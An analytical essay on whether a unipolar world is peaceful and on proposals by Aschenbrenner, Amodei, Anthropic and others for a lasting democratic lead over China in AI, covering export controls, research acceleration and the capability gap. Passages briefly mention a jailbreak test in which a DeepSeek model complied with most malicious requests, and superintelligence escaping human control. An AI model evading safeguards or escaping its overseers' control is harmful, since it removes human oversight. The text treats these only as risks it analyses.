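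Even an active leading state cannot attend to every conflict at once. While the United States was focused on Kosovo, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir. Both had nuclear weapons, so this was a war between major powers, the only one Monteiro found in the period. The timing fits his theory, but he notes that Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

**Offensive dominance** means changing the existing order in the leading state's favor, and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam had hoped that France or Russia would prevent it. France, Russia, and China all opposed the war but did little to stop it. The war was intended to stop Iraq from arming, but it gave other weak states a stronger reason to arm. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American officials that their country had nuclear weapons. Iran also expanded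 its nuclear program.

**Disengagement** means leaving other regions to themselves. The leading state then avoids wars with weak states, but the powers in each region are free to fight one another. The withdrawal has to be complete and worldwide, because a state that keeps some alliances and bases will still frighten the states outside its alliances. Monteiro had no case to examine, since the United States had never disengaged in this way.

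### What should count as war

Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but rejected its main conclusion, calling unipolarity "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He called Monteiro's statistics "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" He argued that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century on every other measure he listed: the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war in a given year, the size and cost of armed forces relative to population and output, and the chance that a given person dies in organized violence.

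The dates support him. Eleven of Monteiro's 13 war years come from those two wars. Wohlforth noted that both soon changed from wars between states into campaigns against insurgents, in support of new, internationally recognized governments. Those campaigns caused well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990, and it is not clear how a theory about the incentives of states explains them. If each invasion counts only until the enemy government fell, the United States was at war with another state in four of the 22 years, or 18%, the same share as for great powers under multipolarity.

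The comparison also depends on the unit. Wars per great-power year are a better measure of how warlike a typical great power is, while wars per calendar year are a better measure of how often any great power goes to war. The multipolar period had about six great powers at a time, which lowers its rate per great-power year. Per calendar year, Monteiro's figures amount to a new war involving a great power about every four years under multipolarity, every five and a half years under unipolarity and every 15 years under the bipolarity of the Cold War.

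Wohlforth's measures are also limited, because they show how much violence there was but not what prevented more of it. Monteiro had already noted that polarity's role in the falling death toll is hard to isolate, and that the United States had built an expensive military designed partly to keep casualties low. A defender of unipolarity also cannot entirely set aside the insurgencies, because they followed invasions that the United States could undertake with little fear that another great power would intervene.

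Wohlforth also wanted unipolarity compared with other systems. Protection from a great power is unreliable in any system, and alliances can spread or prolong wars as well as deter them. Many scholars think the superpower rivalry made regional wars far deadlier. Wohlforth thought unipolarity had allowed the American interventions but had not required them, so an "Iraq syndrome" might restrain later presidents, much as Korea and Vietnam had made earlier presidents wary of direct intervention.

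### What one unipolar period can prove

Modern history contains one unipolar period, and Monteiro himself considered it too short to test a theory like his. The absence of great-power war during that period is weak evidence that unipolarity prevents such wars. If they still broke out at random at Levy's long-run rate of one per decade, a rough calculation puts the chance of seeing none in 22 years at about 11%. The chance of seeing none from 1946 to 2011 would be about one in 700, or one in 100 if Korea is allowed as a single exception. Something almost certainly changed after 1945, but the world was bipolar for two-thirds of that time, so unipolarity cannot be the whole explanation and may be only a small part of it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious alternative, since they were present throughout.

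On great-power war, the record is compatible with Wohlforth's theory but gives it little independent support. It does not support a simple claim in either direction about war in general. In 2022, a decade after Wohlforth's reply, nuclear-armed Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a weaker neighbor with no formal great-power ally. Wohlforth's theory did not predict peace between states like these.

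If the statistics cannot settle the matter, the next best test is whether Monteiro's mechanism is specific to unipolarity. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, raised this question in a roundtable on the 2014 book in which Monteiro expanded his theory (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015). The mechanism involves a commitment problem, in which neither side can make its promises believable. A weak state cannot convince the leading state that it will never build nuclear weapons, and the leading state cannot convince the weak one that it will never attack.

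Beckley argued that this problem arises between any strong state and a weak enemy, however many great powers there are. The United States and the Soviet Union both clashed with weak states during the Cold War. He also argued that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991, and that all the states Monteiro worried about had begun theirs under bipolarity. Beckley added that a sole great power has less reason to fight in remote places, because no rival could gain from a defeat there.

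Monteiro answered that unipolarity worsens the problem but does not create it. A weak state without a protector gains more from nuclear weapons, and the leading state risks less by attacking, since no other great power will come to the victim's aid. Most of the hostile states already had nuclear programs when the Cold War ended, which would explain why no new ones appeared. He conceded, however, that this mechanism accounted for only one major war, in Iraq. He also called comparisons between types of system "futile", because wars are too rare to test them, though four years earlier he had used such a comparison to describe unipolarity as the most conflict-prone system. His account of how a dominant state gets into wars with isolated weak ones is plausible, but there is no good evidence that dominant states do so more often than great powers in other systems.

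*Theory of Unipolar Politics* also considers whether preponderance can last, a question the article had set aside. Monteiro argues that it can in a nuclear world, depending on how the leading state behaves. A rising power with nuclear weapons does not need to match the leading state's conventional forces to survive, and will try to do so only if the leading state expands its military dominance in the rising power's region, abandons that region, or tries to hold back the rising power's economic growth. Monteiro therefore recommends "defensive accommodation", which combines defensive dominance with acceptance of rivals' growth. He admits that this would keep American forces in frequent small wars and might eventually let other economies overtake the American one.

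Beckley doubted that accommodation would satisfy China. Its defense budget had grown by 170% in the decade to 2015, and some of its goals, such as control of Taiwan, did not depend on American policy. Monteiro replied that the buildup was still regional and that China could not sustain a long military campaign outside East Asia.

Their disagreement matters for a lead in AI because Monteiro's condition is hard to meet. If AI becomes as important to the economy as supporters of a lasting lead expect, withholding advanced chips from China would be an attempt to hold back China's growth. Monteiro also says that his theory would no longer apply if the leading state could destroy every other state's nuclear arsenal in a first strike.

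## Proposals for a lasting democratic lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to give a leading state the ability to destroy its rivals' nuclear arsenals in a first strike, a case that Monteiro's theory leaves out. He argues this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Most current proposals for a lasting democratic lead start from that chapter and an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024.

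### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner wants an American-led alliance of democracies to be about two years ahead of China when superintelligence arrives. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. The coalition had no clear advantage in numbers over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

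Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligent systems compress a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could open a military gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would also defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find missile submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

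The comparison with the Gulf War is weaker than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the United States had spent years building its new weapons and training with them. A country two years ahead in AI models still has to turn designs into factories and armed forces. Aschenbrenner admits that this could delay a military advantage, but suggests that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces much sooner.

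His most urgent demand is to secure American AI labs against theft. He expects China to build power plants and data centers faster than the United States and to steal the training methods it lacks. He considered such theft trivially easy given the labs' security in 2024. A thief that took the weights of a system able to do AI research could begin its own rapid series of improvements and, if it were less cautious, finish first.

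Aschenbrenner credits American preeminence with the peace of recent decades and expects a new preeminence to extend that peace through a bargain with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems because it would have no hope of winning. He doubts that a treaty could work before then. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater would have gained little from a secret crash program. But a state that broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months.

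Aschenbrenner intends the bargain to prevent a first strike, but the United States would offer it only when its victory was in sight, and by then the trailing side would have the most reason to attack. He himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, since a trailing state would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centers before the gap became permanent.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's framing of AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. He also has money at stake. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

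### The entente and the "eternal 1991"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the benefits than fighting "a superior foe".

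Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The reasoning resembles Wohlforth's second premise, that states do not compete with a leader they cannot hope to beat, but adds a reward for giving up. Amodei called the strategy his "current guess" and said that even a temporary advantage might be enough. He credited the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute that works on defense.

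Three months later Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), described the choice in terms of polarity. If China could obtain millions of advanced chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI systems would help build their successors. He applied these terms to AI alone, but he expected the rest of national power to follow from it. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was the safest kind, but Amodei doubted that such a balance would last, because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses of AI.

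404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* interprets Amodei's essay as presenting a choice between American and Chinese world domination. Amodei wrote in a footnote that the aim was to keep authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. But the harsher reading has some basis, because he also wrote that the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

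In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that even a stable balance between AI powers would be a bad outcome, because each authoritarian government could use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within, which the Chinese government would see as a threat to its rule. Aschenbrenner would instead promise China noninterference, which its government would see as a guarantee that it could stay in power.

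Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors that might misuse AI to seize or entrench power. He also lists AI companies. To reduce these risks, he proposes banning certain uses, such as mass surveillance of a country's own citizens.

People outside the AI companies also supported a democratic lead. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published in December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to start working with its allies at once to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI and defense companies, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

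### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic turned the general idea of a lasting democratic lead into a target. The paper describes two possible versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects AI to be able to transform the economy and the balance of power.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules for the technology. Most of the world runs on American AI. The lead attracts partners, who enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead.

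In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, uses it to hack other countries' infrastructure, and sells cheap data centers and "good enough" models to poorer countries. Anthropic expects this outcome if the US government does no more than it does now.

The company recommends three policies. The first is to close the gaps in chip controls, including smuggling, the use of data centers outside China, and sales of chipmaking equipment. The second is to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models, for example by making the practice clearly illegal and letting American companies share evidence of it. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers do not establish themselves in other countries.

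Anthropic's claim about peace is a single sentence in its first scenario, where America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Anthropic does not explain which acts would be deterred or how. Deterrence works only if the other side knows what the leader can do, and some of the most important AI capabilities are hard to display. For example, a government that reveals a way into an enemy's computer networks gives the enemy a chance to close it.

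Anthropic argues that a close race would harm safety because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its evidence is that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason not to want Chinese labs in the lead, but they do not show that a close race makes any developer more careless.

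### Amodei's coalition of June 2026

A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) expanded the coalition's role. He predicts that AI will become the main source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Coalition members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, apply compatible safety rules, spread AI's economic and medical benefits, defend each other, and cooperate on unemployment caused by AI. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home.

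Amodei wants the benefits of joining the coalition, and the disadvantages of staying outside it, to keep growing. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it does not, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the governments that remain committed to repression. Under this plan, either no trailing side remains or the coalition contains one indefinitely. China could join only by changing how it governs its own people, a much larger concession than the arms limits Aschenbrenner would ask for.

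### The aims of the US government

A US executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan published that July called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Officials use "dominance" to cover several goals. The order cites economic competitiveness as well as national security, and the plan promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

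Anthropic supports those exports. Amodei is wary of the thinking behind them because he believes AI will reset the whole strategic contest and governments should not treat it as part of trade policy. He is especially scornful of the argument that selling chips to China helps America win. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

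The government has also been less willing to regulate than Amodei would like. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 recognized that frontier models pose national security risks but favored voluntary partnerships with companies over mandatory approval. Ten days later, and one day after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by removing access for every customer. Dominance for the United States and a lead shared among democracies are different goals, though the same policies can serve both. The Commerce Department's order treated citizens of allied democracies the same as citizens of China.

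### Spending a lead, keeping it and making it permanent

In these proposals, "lead" covers three goals that partly conflict: a temporary advantage to use for safety work, an ongoing advantage, and permanent dominance.

A temporary lead is useful because the leader can give up some of it, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in" part of the lead. A leader that was two years ahead could delay for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If the trailing side kept up its pace, a six-month delay would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only one month of a seven-month lead, the average that Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025.

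This arithmetic assumes that the trailing side cannot steal the leader's work during the delay. If it stole the model the leader was holding back, the leader would have given up six months and then lost the rest of its lead. The trailing side would also have a model that the leader's developers did not yet consider safe.

It is also uncertain whether a leader would use its lead this way. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave access to about 40 organizations, by Fudan University's count. Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more at the time, so its decision suggests that even a modest lead leaves some room for caution. But American companies also race each other, and a longer lead over China would not slow them down.

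With a standing margin, the leader stays a fixed distance ahead for as long as it can. This is closest to Anthropic's target, since the company says the competition has no finish line. The leader cannot slow down much for safety, because it has to win back every month it gives up. The trailing side would keep getting stronger, and by 2030 China would have the capabilities the United States had in 2028. If a new generation of models briefly put China's nuclear forces at risk, the danger would pass when China caught up to that generation and might return with the next. The leader would also have to prevent serious theft every year.

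Permanent dominance means a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how its believers expect it to come about. AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then develops weapons that can neutralize its rivals' defenses at little cost, and could use them, or threaten to, to shut down every other advanced AI program. Theft could prevent this outcome only if it happened before the leader could stop its rivals from using what they had stolen.

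The proposals shift between seeking a temporary lead and a permanent one. Aschenbrenner begins with a margin for safety but also predicts "complete dominance". Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the lead in its first scenario keeps growing and reinforces itself. Amodei writes of a temporary advantage that might become durable. Whether the leader will be ahead for two years or means to stay ahead forever could determine whether the trailing side is safer waiting or fighting. None of the proposals explains how China could tell which kind of rival it was facing.

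### Whether anyone could control the result

People who expect permanent dominance assume that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as their main disagreement with people who expect human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. Amadori and colleagues are not neutral, since one of them, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

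In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's entente essay, the physicist Max Tegmark attacks the assumption. He argues that if democracies scale quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He also argues that researchers are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it, so whichever side builds it first is likely to lose control of it. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes.

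Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would allow such tools if they met national safety standards, but would hold back general intelligence until developers could give numerical guarantees, like the failure rates that regulators demand for jet engines. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards in their own interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and to coordinate afterwards.

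A commenter on the post replied that one must weigh the danger of losing control against that of permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25% and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. Someone with those beliefs might reasonably choose to race, but Tegmark, who thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time, would not. The choice also depends on how much racing lowers one risk and raises the other, which the commenter's numbers do not include.

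Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control, and treats this danger as a reason to be far ahead. Tegmark's argument is therefore weaker against a temporary lead than against permanent dominance, provided that researchers can solve the control problem while the lead lasts.

Tegmark's own plan also has a gap. An unsafe drug harms the people who take it and gives no government power over another, but a government that thought it could control general intelligence would expect an enormous military gain from building it first. Self-interest would therefore keep both countries within their standards only while both shared Tegmark's pessimism about controlling it. Tegmark has campaigned for such limits for years. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

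### How quickly a lead would matter

About two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding responded in his newsletter ChinAI with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He compares the company's thinking to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded.

Ding's main objection is about speed. Anthropic says a government can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. He expects AI to require similar changes in how organizations work. OpenAI encountered this need when a team of three engineers built a product entirely from AI-written code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the code.

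Ding also doubts that China would put equally good models to better use, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the choice between two scenarios because the two countries' industries are so entangled. Perplexity, an American AI company, for example, offers its customers a Chinese model.

On safety, Ding cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows only its own capability. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is high. The model varies the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, so it is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's claim. Ding also makes the more practical point that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, a drawback he thinks Anthropic should acknowledge.

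Ding's criticism of the company's forecasts is less convincing. He mocks it for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and says such AI always seems to be two years away. One reader of his newsletter replied that Ding was not taking seriously the possibility that AI could improve massively in a short time. Recent progress supports the reader. Anthropic figures reported by Fudan University show that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main software by May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. The tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to about 12 hours.

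Fast progress in models does not refute Ding's argument about diffusion, because armies may still be slow to adopt them. If he is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months would bring much less power than its advocates hope. Stealing the leader's models would also bring the thief less, because the thief would face the same slow work of putting them to use.

The charge of dogma goes too far. Anthropic discusses the objection that export controls push China to innovate, and it says estimates of the current gap are uncertain. Ding also has a stake in the argument, since he relies heavily on his own book about how technology spreads. He raises a fair concern that many of the people best qualified to criticize Anthropic now work there or hope to.

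### Whose interests the proposals serve

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), argue that Amodei's June essay serves his company. On June 1, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for safety may help to justify that valuation. The mandatory testing Amodei calls for would cost Anthropic little, because it already tests its models extensively, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

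They also see a political motive. The company had clashed with the Trump administration, and a coalition against authoritarian rivals fits the administration's emphasis on technological leadership. They note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, and argue that if he were concerned with the safety of all humanity, the ban would apply everywhere. Amodei limits the ban because such weapons may be necessary to defend against foreign adversaries, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but to people outside the coalition the rule still looks as if it protects only Americans.

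Anthropic does have a commercial interest in a democratic lead, because it would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips and if allied countries bought American AI. But Amodei was making much the same argument in October 2024, long before the share sale, so the timing explains little about why he holds these views. The company has also made expensive choices, such as refusing to give way in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It expected the penalties that followed to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. In Fudan University's article on a pause in AI development, Yao and four colleagues interpret even that dispute as brand-building, but almost anything the company did could be interpreted that way.

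The Fudan authors have a stake of their own, since they work at a leading public university in the country that these proposals aim to keep behind. They say much more about Anthropic's motives than about whether its forecasts are correct. Bias on either side doesn't settle whether the forecasts are correct, so they need to be tested separately.

### A joint slowdown and other alternatives to winning

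On June 4, 2026, three weeks after its paper on the two scenarios, Anthropic took a position somewhat at odds with that paper. According to Fudan University, the company wrote in its report *When AI Builds Itself* that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. It worried that AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human involvement. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, so leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. In practice, those countries would have to include the United States and China.

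The Fudan researchers call this a pause initiative, but in the passage they quote, Anthropic asks for the ability to pause and does not commit to doing so. Five days later the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it of using talk of danger to bring in government restrictions that would protect its position. The researchers' own doubts are mostly about verification. Inspectors can see missile silos, but a developer can train a model inside a private data center, and no independent body exists to check. Anthropic admits that verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control.

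If both sides could verify a slowdown, democracies would no longer need a long lead to have time for safety work, since neither side would lose ground by waiting. The case for a lead would then depend on deterrence and on opposition to authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks that pursuing a lead and negotiating a slowdown support each other, because it expects China to negotiate more seriously when it is behind. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement made in a close race would collapse because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Neither explains why a government far behind would accept a pause that preserved its rival's advantage.

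Researchers at RAND, whose forthcoming paper gave Amodei the name for his entente, have since proposed a strategy that does not depend on winning the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to general intelligence, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as they develop. This would leave it with less to lose if someone stole its best model.

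## Whether an AI lead can be made to last

Wohlforth argued separately that unipolarity was durable and that it was peaceful. Durability and peace are also separate questions for a lead in AI, which could last for decades while the trailing side lived in fear of it, or disappear within a year without a fight. How long it lasts depends on how fast the leader improves its models and how quickly the trailing side can follow.

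### How a lead could widen

Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to turn into an advantage in training methods, and then into a durable lead in AI itself. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A developer with more chips can run more experiments.
2. More experiments lead to more improvements in training methods.
3. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of chips.
4. The more capable model does part of the research for its successor, so the next round goes faster.

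Some observers expect a chip shortage to push Chinese developers toward more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the effect of compute but do not replace it. If a discovery doubles what every chip can do, a country with 11 times as much compute keeps its 11-fold advantage. Making such discoveries also takes chips, because researchers test ideas by training models.

The fourth step used to be mostly a forecast. The best evidence for it so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models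 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

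How much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from chips matters for durability, because a rival may find good models easier to obtain than chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling research labor, which includes work done by AI, raises the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling both labor and compute for experiments doubles the pace. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Once he counts this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

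If he is right, a trailing country with an equally good AI researcher would still progress more slowly for lack of chips. In his model, having 11 times the research compute with the same labor makes progress about three times as fast. The advantage is smaller if competing companies divide the compute and repeat each other's experiments. The exponents are assumptions, and estimates of the labor term are also disputed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff added each day implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

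Cotra (2026) extrapolates from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rival. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and then doubles its pace for a year while its rival's pace stays the same. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 24 months of progress and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from three months to 15. If both sides double their pace instead, the rival can cover the original gap in six weeks.

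American developers cannot keep all of the speed-up that AI brings to research to themselves. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models in their own research. A Chinese model that matches an American one from a few months earlier can also do similar work. The leader has exclusive use only of its unreleased models and the chips to run many copies of them at once.

### The chip advantage and the controls that protect it

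Anthropic cites two outside estimates of the American advantage in compute but does not name who made them. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The other study estimated that if the United States tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

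The two figures measure different things. Huawei's share is based on the new output of two companies and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The elevenfold advantage covers all the compute each country could use and is a forecast of a policy change's effect. Segal's figures for May 2025 give a ratio of five to one.

Export controls are meant to widen that ratio in two ways. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines it could use to make such chips itself. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits on silicon. China has no access to them and relies on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the older machines too, including on their servicing. China also cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data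 to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy.

Executives at top Chinese labs say that American chip export controls hurt them, and they name scarce compute as a chief constraint on their models. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

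Chinese companies can rent American chips instead of smuggling them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese company can rent a chip that it could not buy. Rented chips are a less secure basis for catching up than smuggled ones, because a change in the law could end a company's access to rented chips, while smuggled chips would keep working.

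These leaks make it hard to judge the controls by their results so far. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese labs had stayed close only because of evasion and distillation, and that stopping both would therefore let the lead grow. But if Chinese labs would have stayed close anyway, stricter enforcement would achieve less than the company expects.

### The gap in autumn 2026

Independent tests put the public gap at about three to four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On December 3, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

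The measured gap depends heavily on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and would have been about 53 days when Moonshot launched the model about 11 days earlier. Kimi didn't change between then and December, but a gap measured this way grows by one day every day until the trailing side releases something better.

Scores on a separate measure, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, show the same movement. According to She Zongming's 2026 article on Kimi K3.1 Pro for the Chinese news site iFeng, Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points in early December. Newer American models are the most likely reason for the wider gap, although Artificial Analysis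 also changes the index's tests from time to time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. It used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of four months.

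All these figures are well below Epoch AI's earlier average of seven months for Chinese models. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and not every open-weight model is Chinese. The lead in capability may not have shrunk, however. If the frontier is now moving twice as fast, three and a half months bring as much progress as seven did before.

Tests of public models may also overstate or understate the true lead. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Anthropic says that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models proprietary, so a comparison based on open weights could make China look weaker than it is. Counting back to when the leader was at its rival's current level also understates a growing lead. In the earlier example of a leader working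 at twice its rival's pace for a year, the trailing side would need 15 months to catch up, but the leader would have been at its rival's level only seven and a half months before.

An average can also hide a large gap in a skill with military uses. In July, British and American government institutes tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi's predecessor, K3. The tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The gap did not last long. In October, The Next Web reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, although Moonshot had removed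 material on cyberattacks from its training.

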